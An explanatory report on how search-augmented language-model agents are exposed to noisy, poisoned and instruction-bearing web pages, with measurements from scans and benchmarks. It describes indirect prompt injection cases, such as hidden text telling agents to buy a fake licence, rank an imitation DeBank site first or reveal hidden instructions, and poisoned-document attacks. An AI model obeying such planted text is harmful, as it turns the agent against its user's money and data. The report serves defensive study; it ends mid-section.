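# Risks from noisy or malicious web content in search-augmented language-model agents, and the case for fewer unneeded searches

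## What does a language-model agent take in when it searches the web?

A language model is a program that continues text. It learns from text written before some date, so it has no information about later events, and its recall of obscure subjects is unreliable. To fill these gaps, developers build search agents, in which a language model can send queries to a search engine and use the results in its answer or its next action. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all work this way. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of these four products and found that the products search more often than they used to.

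When an agent searches the web, strangers write part of what the model reads. Some pages are outdated or wrong, some exist to sell something, and a few contain text meant to take control of any agent that reads them. Skipping an unneeded search avoids the bad pages it would have returned. This is a reason to search less, but an incomplete one, because a useful search can also return a page that shows another to be false.

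### One question, from query to answer

*Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who use its model Claude, includes an example in which the model looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model first writes that it will search, then writes the query "claude shannon birth date". Software outside the model runs the query and returns a list of results, each with an address, a title, the date the page was last updated and some of its content. In this example, the list has one entry, from Wikipedia. The system adds the results to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads at once, including the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model then gives the date and cites the page.

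The exchange used 6,039 input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), for a question that needs perhaps ten. It may also be a mild case of over-searching, which is running a search that cannot improve the answer. According to the same documentation, Claude answers questions about established facts without searching, and Shannon's birth date is well established.

Harder questions take more steps. *RAVine*, a 2025 framework for evaluating search agents, reduces web research to two tools: *RAVine* (2025) has a search tool, which takes a query and returns the most relevant pages, and a fetch tool, which takes an address and returns the text of that page. After each use the model either calls a tool again or answers. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) gives the loop in one line. Write $H_t$ for everything in the agent's history at step $t$, $a_t$ for the search it chooses and $d_t$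 for the documents that come back. Then

$$H_{t+1} = H_t \oplus (a_t, d_t),$$

where $\oplus$ means joining one piece of text to the end of another. Nothing in this rule ever removes a document. A bad page that arrives in the first round is still in the context when the model writes its answer, and it can affect the rounds in between, since Amani and colleagues found that later queries increasingly borrow their words from earlier results.

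With basic search, every result goes into Claude's context, and Anthropic warns that much of it can be irrelevant. Newer versions of the search tool let the model write a short program that filters the results before they enter the context. This filtering is meant to save tokens, and because it selects for relevance, it may miss a false page that is on topic.

In data that Amani and colleagues collected, ChatGPT sent an average of 3.1 queries per user prompt when it searched, and got back 43 web addresses. Grok sent 4.6 queries and got 41 addresses, Claude sent 1.8 and got 17, and DeepSeek sent 2.6 and got 14. Few of these addresses appear in the answer. DeepSeek cited about a third of them, ChatGPT 13% and Grok less than 2%, so a user who checks every citation checks only part of what the model took in. The uncited pages may still have shaped the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between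 14% and 53% of the claims in answers had support in a search result that the answer did not cite, though the model may already have known those claims.

### Instructions and pages in one sequence

Software turns a model's context into a single list of tokens before the model reads it. OpenAI publishes a library that does this with system, developer and user messages for its openly released models. Special tokens mark where each role begins and ends, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents how much these markers differ between model families. Research systems do something similar with ordinary tags. In *Agentic-R* (2026), which trains retrieval for search agents, tags separate the agent's reasoning, its queries, the retrieved passages and the final answer within one running text.

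To a human reader such markers look like walls. To the model they are more tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make the point formally. Let $s$ be the trusted instructions and $u$ the untrusted text. The model receives the two joined together, $s \| u$, and one and the same table converts every token into a vector of numbers. The word "should" gets the same vector in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's blog post. Now suppose that someone sees only the vector and has to guess which side it came from. With both sides equally likely, the best possible guesser still errs with probability

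$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted vectors have the same distribution and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap at all. Because instructions and web pages share most of their vocabulary, TV is below 1 and the error is above zero. The second half of the argument concerns attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in its input. Through attention, page text feeds into the same computation that produces decisions such as whether to call a tool.

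The argument is straightforward for the raw vectors. But Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that trusted and untrusted text still overlap in the model's inner layers, where context has already changed each vector. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect separation inside the model. It does not estimate how often a well-trained model will go wrong, and it does not apply to systems in which a separate program decides which actions to allow.

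In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares language models with databases. A programmer can tell a database engine that an input is data, and the engine will then never run it as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to enforce this distinction, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train a model to give page text less authority, and clear markers also help. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. So a model may well have learned to treat a web page as data, but the input format does not guarantee that it will.

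### Who decides to search, and how often

The oldest of the common designs searches before every answer. It comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes traditional RAG systems as retrieving once and generating once. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for search agents, includes a web version that sends the user's question to Google word for word and gives the model the top five pages, cut to 2,000 tokens each. Up to 10,000 tokens of web text enter the context whether or not the model needed them. Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, still always searches before its search model responds.

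In the second design, the model decides whether to call a search tool, so how often it searches depends heavily on the model. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one, read the results and then wrote the next.

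Deep research systems search in multiple rounds. The version that Dong and colleagues tested splits the question into smaller ones, searches for each, and then uses a reflection step to judge whether the findings suffice. If they do not, it revises the smaller questions and searches again, for up to three rounds of two queries each. Commercial systems can run far longer, and developers should expect tasks to take tens of minutes, according to OpenAI's *Deep research* guide. Deep research is also no longer clearly separate from ordinary tool use. OpenAI's current documentation recommends its general model GPT-6.2 Astra, at higher reasoning effort, for long research, and describes a setting that removes the usual cap on how much text the search may return. Anthropic estimates one to three searches for a single-fact question and ten or more for research that compares several things.

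### The open web and the private collection

Many systems retrieve documents only from private collections, such as a company's manuals or a law firm's case files. Dong and colleagues distinguish these systems from search agents by who controls the source. The owner of a private collection chose its contents, can inspect them, and can delete a bad document once someone finds it. A search agent gets its pages from the constantly changing web, through an index that another company runs and ranks by unpublished rules. The agent's developer cannot remove a false page from the web and may not know it exists until a user complains.

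Attackers also face different obstacles in the two settings. To corrupt a private collection, they need some way to write to it. On the web, anyone can publish, so the difficulty is getting the page to rank. A private collection isn't necessarily curated, however. An office mailbox, for example, is private but regularly receives messages from strangers.

Domain lists are a middle option. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let developers restrict searches to sites they name, up to 100 of them in OpenAI's case. For a question about a medicine, a short list of regulators and medical databases makes sense. A list helps less when it includes sites where the public writes the content, because the developer has no control over who writes there. Such sites are prominent in what agents read. Amani and colleagues found that reddit.com and youtube.com dominated the search results of ChatGPT and Grok, though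 neither appeared in Claude's results.

### Noisy, misleading and instruction-bearing pages

Noisy content is retrieved text that is irrelevant, outdated or of low quality but not intended to deceive the agent. For example, a user asks when the town museum opens on Sundays, the agent answers from a page that lists the hours for 2019, and the user arrives to find the museum closed.

Misleading content supports a false conclusion about what the user asked. A poisoned document is misleading content that someone has deliberately written to make a model give a false or harmful answer. For example, someone might write a page to persuade shopping assistants that a kettle won a design prize that never existed.

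Some web pages contain instructions written for the agent. For example, a pancake recipe might include a line asking any AI system that summarises it to mention penguins. If the agent does so, it has followed an instruction from someone other than its user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when someone plants the instructions to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

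Real pages do not always fit neatly into these categories. Dong and colleagues class prompt injection and harmful output as adversarial risks, and misinformation, biased content and advertising as non-adversarial. This is defensible because many people who publish false claims believe them, and an advertisement aimed at human shoppers can mislead an agent even if its author never thought of agents. Since intent is hard to judge from a page, it is more practical to distinguish pages by their effect on the agent. Noisy and misleading pages distort the agent's beliefs about the world, and sometimes its actions as a result, whereas a planted instruction can change the task itself.

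### Exposure, susceptibility and reach

Harm from retrieved content needs a bad document to get in, the model to fall for it, and some consequence to follow. In symbols,

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{deceived} \mid \text{exposure}) \times \text{harm if deceived}.$$

Exposure is the chance that at least one bad document enters the context during a task, and it grows with the number of pages. If each page is bad with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ pages give an exposure of $1-(1-p)^n$. If, for illustration, one page in a hundred is bad, DeepSeek's average of 14 results gives an exposure of 13%, and ChatGPT's average of 43 gives 35%. The true relation is more complicated, because bad pages probably cluster around certain subjects and an agent may not open every result.

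The middle factor, susceptibility, is the chance that an agent is misled or hijacked, given that a bad document is in its context. It depends on the model, its instructions, and the other pages in the context. Because those pages matter, susceptibility is linked to exposure, the first factor. Another search raises exposure, but it may lower susceptibility if it returns a page that contradicts the bad one.

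The final factor is what the agent can do. An agent that only writes text can give a wrong answer, which a reader may catch. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that an agent that sends email or moves money can take irreversible actions. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. Added abilities also enlarge the attack surface, the points where an outsider can get input into a system. If an agent has long-term memory, for example, a hostile document from a routine search can alter what it remembers and so affect an unrelated session weeks later, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026).

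Most published numbers concern the middle factor. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases or attempts in which the bad content has its intended effect. In the SafeSearch tests, Dong and colleagues add one unreliable page to the genuine results of the agent's first search and check whether the final answer shows the intended fault. The highest ASR they found was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini with a fixed search before every answer. Every test in that set-up exposed the agent to a bad page, and Dong and colleagues caution against reading the figure as a failure rate for deployed systems. When the model can choose whether to search, it may answer from memory and never see the planted page, so a low ASR could in principle reflect fewer searches rather than better judgement.

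Other test suites have the same limitation. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 34 run in sandboxes, closed environments that keep the agent away from real systems, and only one runs on live systems. To estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, we also need to know how often bad pages turn up in ordinary searches, which sandboxes can't measure.

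## How often do web searches return unreliable or hostile pages?

Low-quality pages are common in search results. Planted instructions are rare on the web as a whole, and the largest published scan found them in fewer than one page in 100,000. The two findings are not directly comparable, because the first comes from pages that a search engine returned and the second from an archive of pages that agents may never read.

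### Low-quality pages in ordinary results

Dong and colleagues examined the top-ranked results for a large sample of queries that resembled those of real users and that nobody had targeted. Of 8,933 results, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms, which mass-produce articles to earn advertising money, or from sites of similarly low credibility. These sites had shallow content, heavy advertising or a lack of verifiable sources. ChatGPT gets back 43 addresses on average when it searches, so if the same rate held, nearly two of them would lead to such sites.

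The figure measures quality, which is only loosely related to truth, since a content farm may well list a museum's correct opening hours and a well-referenced page can be wrong. Dong and colleagues list other sources of unreliable information, including sponsored advertisements, manipulated rankings and errors in otherwise reputable sites such as Wikipedia. The sample also doesn't count poisoned documents. Counting them would be much harder, because someone would have to check each page's claims and then work out why the author made them.

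An average also hides differences between subjects. Dong and colleagues say that unusual questions without a settled answer are more likely to lead to poor sources. The 4.3% figure is probably too low for such questions and too high for a question about a famous mathematician's birth date.

### Planted instructions on the public web

The fullest count of planted instructions comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is a single server name, such as shop.example.com). Common Crawl finds pages mainly through links, site maps and feeds, so it can miss servers that nothing points to. To find some of these, they also queried Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for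 machines that respond.

Software then searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 31,206 matches. Many were innocent, because a news article about prompt injection can quote the same phrases as an attack. Two reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and position, inspected examples, and checked the unresolved ones individually. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a machine, rather than as a quotation or explanation of one. To check consistency, they cross-validated 200 entries from each reviewer's share. However, the team accepted every match in response headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers do not display, as genuine because these phrases have no normal use there.

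Of the 27,860 matches in the Common Crawl data, 12,075 were genuine and the rest were false alarms. The genuine matches were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or roughly one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Including Censys and Shodan raises the totals to 15,387 instances, 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The number of hosts grows sevenfold but the number of pages by only a fifth, because Censys added 1,700 hosts with about one page each.

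Most of this text is copied. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of them. The most frequent template, an instruction for any AI system to drop its task and return random numbers, appears on 2,722 pages across 373 hosts. Another, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages, all on two hosts. Page counts can therefore greatly overstate how many people have decided to plant instructions.

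The aims vary more than the wording. One instance can have several aims, so the table's rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce nonsense or excessive text |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse personal details or copyrighted text |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given word in the reply |
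| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Abandon the current task for another |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, or cite the page as an authority |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Much of this is meant to protect a site's content more than to attack users. A site owner who asks AI systems not to copy a biography is objecting to whoever runs the crawler, but an agent that obeys may still fail its user. Reputation manipulation, in the fifth row, mainly targets search systems. Those instructions are meant to change which products and sources an answer recommends, and a user would have little reason to suspect it.

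Four in five of the Common Crawl instances came from the site's own operator. Another 17.6% were in material that third parties supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. About 87% of all instances in the combined data were invisible to a human visitor, so a user who opens a cited page to check it will usually see nothing odd. The instructions also last, as 66% of the Internet Archive's copies of the Common Crawl pages from a year earlier already contained planted instructions.

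These counts are lower bounds because a search for known phrases misses instructions in unfamiliar wording, many of those in languages other than English, and all of those inside images.

### Headers, site files and the trend since 2025

In a more recent and narrower scan, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined only the headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. She found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems. Nearly all of these headers pointed to another resource, often an llms.txt file, in which a site describes itself for language models. Thirty sites attempted injection, 22 of them as pranks. Her company, Signals Corps, also read the llms.txt responses of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two.

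An instruction in a header can affect a model only if the agent's software passes headers to the model. A search tool that returns only titles and page text would omit it. General-purpose agents are more exposed. In Andrews's tests, Anthropic's Claude Code passed headers to the model during everyday jobs such as checking whether a site was running. The models did not act on the instructions by default.

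Google scanned several versions of Common Crawl for *AI threats in the wild* (2026) and saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This relative increase covers only the malicious injections, which were the smaller part of what Google found. It mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or pranks. The security company Forcepoint describes ten live cases it verified in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, with aims that included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, but Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on multiple domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

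### Malicious links in AI search answers

A page can be dangerous without containing any instruction to an AI. A phishing site, which imitates a real service to collect passwords, can harm users when an agent recommends it and they click. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) measured how often this can happen in seven commercial AI search engines, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Grok.

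The researchers started with about 24,000 addresses from three public databases of malicious sites, most of them collected in 2024. They kept the sites that still responded and had valid certificates, dropped shared services such as cloud storage, and had three annotators check the rest. This left 325 sites, from which they drew 100 at random. The sites impersonated or exploited familiar subjects, such as the Chrome browser, Netflix and cryptocurrency exchanges. For each site, GPT-4o extracted five keywords from the page. The researchers then queried the engines with the keywords, with a natural-language question and with the address itself.

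Luo and colleagues graded each response by where the malicious link appeared and whether the answer warned about it. The worst responses cited the link without a warning. Milder ones cited it with a warning or included it only in the longer list of sources. In total, 47% of responses were risky, and 34% cited harmful content directly in the answer. Natural-language questions produced slightly fewer of the worst responses than queries that contained the address.

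The 47% figure comes from queries that each began with a known malicious site and used keywords from that site's own text. It therefore measures how well the engines screen out a bad page when one exists and closely matches the query. The study did not measure how often ordinary queries have such a match, so the figure is not a rate of danger for AI search in general. The engines have also changed since the study, when ChatGPT Search ran on GPT-4o. Traditional search engines have the same problem. In a comparison covering 2,875 result addresses, Luo and colleagues found the AI engines both safer and more useful than traditional ones.

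Models can also give bad links without searching. In 2025 the security company Netcraft found that 34% of the websites AI assistants cited for a brand did not belong to that brand, and it attributed the risk to addresses that the models had made up. Netcraft's later report, *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, finds that wrong citations increasingly come from current web data. Skipping a search can prevent errors that come from web data, but it may well make made-up addresses more likely. Netcraft also recorded a case, reported by SC Media, in which Perplexity gave a phishing link as its first source when asked for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo.

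### Two campaigns and a theft

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026), the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that planted instructions for AI agents in web pages and promoted those pages in search results. It reported that the first used a site posing as documentation for a fake Python library. The operators filled the page with keywords so that it would rank in searches by people and agents looking for help installing the library. They used hidden text to tell agents that the only way to fix an error was to buy a $3 licence, and made the same offer to human developers in the visible text. Zscaler also linked ten software repositories to similar sites.

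The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden text with instructions for AI systems to treat the imitation as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first.

These pages were live, but the failures Zscaler reports come from its own tests. It built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the models paid for the licence. The cryptocurrency wallet on the first site had received real payments, though for larger amounts, and Zscaler suspects the same criminals had used it in earlier schemes. The campaigns therefore show that criminals now write pages for agents and promote them in search, but not that any deployed agent has paid.

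The best-known case of an actual loss is older and did not involve an autonomous agent. In November 2024 a developer asked ChatGPT Search for code to use with Solana, a cryptocurrency network. According to Dong and colleagues, the code came from an unreliable page on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It sent the developer's private key, the secret that controls a cryptocurrency account, to a fake Solana service. Thieves emptied the account within 30 minutes, and he lost about $2,500. Luo and colleagues also describe the case, but both papers rely on the same Twitter thread. Nothing in either account suggests that the page contained instructions to the model. The theft required only that the model pass on ordinary-looking code and that the developer run it.

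### Why a share of pages is not a share of what agents read

Suppose that a fraction $b$ of all pages are bad, and that agents read a bad page $k$ times as often as the average page. Then the fraction of bad pages among those that agents read is

$$r = k\,b.$$

Khodayari and colleagues estimate $b$ for explicit planted instructions at about 8 in a million. If $k$ were 1, an agent would have to read well over 100,000 pages, on average, to find one page with such instructions. If promotion made these pages a hundred times as likely to be read as the average page ($k = 100$), about 8 in every 10,000 pages the agent read would contain them. None of the scans measures $k$, and some evidence suggests a higher value while other evidence suggests a lower one.

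Search engines favour popular sites, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions among the 10,000 most popular domains, with a concentration between ranks 100,000 and one million. Rates were elevated even on some popular sites in categories such as job listings and shopping. The hosts that Censys found may be even less likely to appear in search results, since no other page needs to link to them. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, in which 28% published an llms.txt file and 97% of those files never received a request, so any instructions planted in the unrequested files would have reached no one.

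Attackers can make hostile pages more likely to appear by targeting particular searches, as in both campaigns reported by Zscaler. In the first, the attackers invented the library that people were supposed to search for, so there was no genuine documentation to compete with. *NOKEScam*, a study of scam sites that use nonsense keywords to appear in search engines, shows that this can work on a large scale. Over seven months it identified 153,975 such keywords across 68,863 domains, and the scam sites drew an average of more than 30,000 page views a day. Almost nobody else has written about a meaningless phrase, so even a poor page can rank first for it. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of other obscure topics, such as a product that launched this morning or a rare side effect of a drug. These are also subjects on which a model's memory is weakest and a search is most likely to be useful.

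The 4.3% figure from Dong and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty because their sample consists of results that a search engine had already ranked. It may still differ from the rate among pages an agent reads, because agents write their own queries, often several per question, and may open only some of the results.

A site that recognises an AI agent can also show it a different page from the one other visitors get. Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classed the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classed Common Crawl's crawler as one. This classification is harmless in itself, but if a site plants instructions only in the pages it serves to particular agents and gives crawlers the ordinary page, those instructions will never appear in Common Crawl's archive. To measure exposure directly, researchers would need records of the pages that deployed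 agents received, including the text passed to the model.

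## How do misleading documents change an agent's answers?

A bad page harms a user only if the agent relies on it. In several tests from 2026, adding one false page to a large collection of true ones caused a strong model to change most of its correct answers to wrong ones. In another set of tests, the best agents went wrong in about one case in twenty. The tests differ in how easily the agent could find the truth, where the false page appeared and which models were tested, so no single figure describes how easily false pages mislead search agents.

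### How noise displaces a correct answer

After a search, an agent can draw on both what the model learned in training and the text it retrieved. For searching to be useful, the agent must sometimes let retrieved text override what the model learned. This causes errors when an incorrect page overrides correct knowledge.

A page can mislead an agent even if every statement on it is true. Suppose a user asks for the population of Springfield, Illinois, and the search returns an accurate page about Springfield, Missouri. The agent may give the Missouri figure, even when it would have answered correctly from memory.

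Searching therefore helps with some questions and hurts with others. Suppose a model answers a fraction $K$ of questions correctly without help. If searching rescues a fraction $g$ of the questions it would have got wrong, and spoils a fraction $\ell$ of those it would have got right, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-K)\,g - K\,\ell.$$

As the model's own knowledge improves, $K$ rises, which leaves fewer answers to rescue and more to spoil.

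Researchers were measuring how retrieved passages affect models' answers before search agents became common. In 2024 Chen and colleagues tested whether models could ignore irrelevant passages and resist false ones, and Cuconasu and colleagues studied how the relevance, position and number of passages affected answers. According to *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, studies of this kind generally gave the model a fixed set of passages, so it could not search again to check a doubtful claim.

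More recently, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues found that retrieved passages can raise or lower accuracy. Their paper, *SafeSearch: Do Not Trade Safety for Utility in LLM Search Agents*, is separate from Dong and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. They tested four small models with and without passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, retrieved using the user's exact words. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the passages raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 39.2% to 48.8%. On Bamboogle, whose questions Google fails to answer correctly, the passages lowered the accuracy of all four models. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 26.1% to 18.1%, and the largest model's fell from 37.9% to 29.1%.

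Nobody had planted anything in that copy of Wikipedia, so the most likely explanation for the drops is that the passages were related to the questions but didn't answer them. However, Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and one of the four drops was under two percentage points. When the models could choose their own searches, the two smallest did worse on Bamboogle than they had from memory, and the other two did better.

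Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested the effects of irrelevance and falsehood separately. They intercepted each search and had a language model write the single page that the agent received. This let them make a page irrelevant, fill it with factual errors, or give it the address of a known fake-news site while keeping its content accurate. They ran 12 systems on 400 questions under seven conditions.

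On HotpotQA, which asks about Wikipedia topics, the systems answered many questions correctly from memory, even when every page they received was false. They could not do this on BrowseComp-Plus, Rousseau and colleagues' other source of questions, because models cannot answer its questions without documents. Several openly released agents also answered confidently from pages with obvious signs of an untrustworthy source. Those pages were otherwise accurate, so the answers may still have been correct, but an agent that ignores such signs will presumably also trust a false page from the same site.

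Dong and colleagues looked for a similar effect on the live web. GPT-5-mini wrote 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, and Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, answered each one with and without Google Search. Its two answers differed on 46 questions. The researchers read these cases and found that most of the answers given with search were more accepting of risky treatments, often because the search had returned unreliable sources such as anecdotal blogs.

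The figure of 46 counts every changed answer, including any that were corrections, and leaves out cases where a poor page confirmed an answer that was already wrong. A few answers might also have changed if the model had answered twice, since language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Still, the comparison shows that ordinary search results, which nobody had manipulated for the test, can lead a small model to give worse medical advice.

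### Poisoned documents

An attacker who writes a poisoned document chooses in advance which wrong answer the model should give. The best-known early demonstration is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. A poisoned document has to match the expected question closely enough for the software to retrieve it, and it has to support the false answer well enough for the model to repeat it.

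Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, report that the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five misleading documents per question, even for facts that the model knew. They also ran the attack themselves against GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, on three sets of questions. It succeeded on 64–87% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 74–82% to 13–33%.

Later, in *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) added only one poisoned document per question and measured attack success rates between 61% and 91% on four models with at most 8 billion parameters. However, the collections they searched held only 115 to 9,139 genuine passages, while the full versions hold millions of documents. In the smallest collection, there were nearly as many poisoned documents (100) as genuine ones, so the poisoned documents had little competition for a place in the results.

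In both studies, the attacker could write to the collection, and the system retrieved documents only once before answering. A search agent can keep searching after it finds a false page, which should help it.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested how a false article in search results affects an agent's answers. They built four miniature internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites. The people, companies and events were fictional, so the models could not answer from memory. In half of the runs, a false article appeared at the top of the search results. The agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds, far more than the questions required.

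GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% when a false article was present. It averaged only slightly more searches and page reads per question (6.61, up from 6.45), and the models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The comparison with people used a small sample of questions, and the participants knew that the world was synthetic, but it shows that the questions were answerable.

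*DRNOISE* tests newer models on a harder task. No single true document states the answer to any of its 100 questions. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time, so the agent has to combine certificate records with delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking business document that names a different supplier.

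| Model | Test | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shah and Ozgur | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | Shah and Ozgur | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | *DRNOISE* | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | *DRNOISE* | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | *DRNOISE* | 81.7% | 15.7% |

The four strongest models switched to the false page's exact wrong answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they solved without the page.

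### Why agents stop at the false answer

An agent can adopt a false claim because it never finds the evidence against it, or because it finds the evidence and does not use it. *DRNOISE* expresses this as

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1,$$

where $d$ is the probability of giving the false answer and $r$ is the probability that the agent finds a refutation before it stops searching. If it finds none, it gives the false answer with probability $\delta_0$. If it does find one, it still gives the false answer with probability $\delta_1$.

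Stopping early can cause many errors even when the agent reasons perfectly from what it has. Suppose that refuting the claim takes $m$ further steps, that the agent stops with probability $s$ before each of them, and that it accepts the claim if it stops. Even if it always answers correctly once it has the refutation ($\delta_1 = 0$), it gives the false answer with probability

$$1-(1-s)^m.$$

For example, this is 59% when $s = 0.2$ and $m = 4$. A larger search budget does not help an agent that has already decided to stop.

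GPT-5.4's behaviour in the tests fits this account. Every run with the false page also retrieved at least one true record, but the average number of searches fell from 7.1 without the page to 4.5 with it, and the share of runs that collected a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. When the researchers put all the records directly into the context, the model solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with it. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from incomplete evidence, but some do not. In two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer even after its searches had returned an explicit refutation.

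The benchmark is also deliberately unfavourable, because the agent can read the false answer in one sentence but must work out the true one in several steps. When a report that stated the true answer outright replaced one set of records, GPT-5.4 solved 63 tasks instead of 12, though more than a third of its answers were still wrong. Many everyday questions resemble this easier version, because several pages state the right answer plainly.

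Misleading documents can also change the conclusions of long research reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and wrote documents to support it. No report reached the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7% endorsed it when one was present. Adding more documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three.

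Timing mattered much more. When the false material arrived before the research began, 40.5% of reports adopted its conclusion, but when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report, 85.5% did. An agent that sees the false material early can still find better information during its research.

Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading. Those five included the three models that ran the research systems, yet those three endorsed the documents' claims when asked to write a report. An agent's failure to reject a false page therefore does not prove that its underlying model lacks the knowledge or skill to do so.

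The appearance of a source also affected the results. Documents styled as research papers succeeded in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 adopted the false claim on 84% of the tasks it could otherwise solve when the claim came from a trade publication, compared with 54% when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post. Agents evidently give some weight to where a claim appears to come from. But the institutions and publications in these tests were made up, and a false page can look like a research paper as easily as a true one.

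Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, did somewhat better with one misleading document, endorsing the false conclusion in 27% of reports. The rate rose to 54% with three documents. Zhu and colleagues could not alter its web searches, so they supplied the documents as local sources, which the system may treat differently from web pages.

### The SafeSearch benchmark

The tests described so far measure whether an agent repeats a particular false answer. SafeSearch, published by Dong and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, was built to cover a wider range of harm. It has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, misinformation and prompt injection. The user's question is innocent in every case. For example, when a user asks which antivirus program best protects against ransomware, the agent may recommend a product because a page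 promotes it, regardless of its quality.

A language model, o4-mini, devised each case, including guidelines for the unreliable page and a checklist for recognising the harmful result. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote the page. The researchers then tested each case on a simple agent that used Qwen3-8B, and kept it only if the agent failed with the page and did not fail without it. About 31% of the advertising cases passed this filter, but only 7% of the cases for harmful output and prompt injection did. The filter removes tests that could never succeed, but because every remaining case had already misled one small model, the measured rates are probably higher than an unfiltered set would give.

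The unreliable page appears alongside five real ones, but only in the first search's results, so an agent that searches again can discover the problem. Dong and colleagues tested 17 models, nine proprietary and eight open, and ran each case three times. They covered all three common designs: a fixed search before every answer, a search tool that the model may call up to three times, and deep research.

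GPT-4.1-mini also judged each answer against the checklist. Two of the researchers separately labelled 200 answers and agreed with the model on 96% and 98% of them. Without the unreliable page, the model flagged an average of 0.81% of answers, so nearly all the failures in the main tests come from the page.

Five models went through all three designs, with these ASRs:

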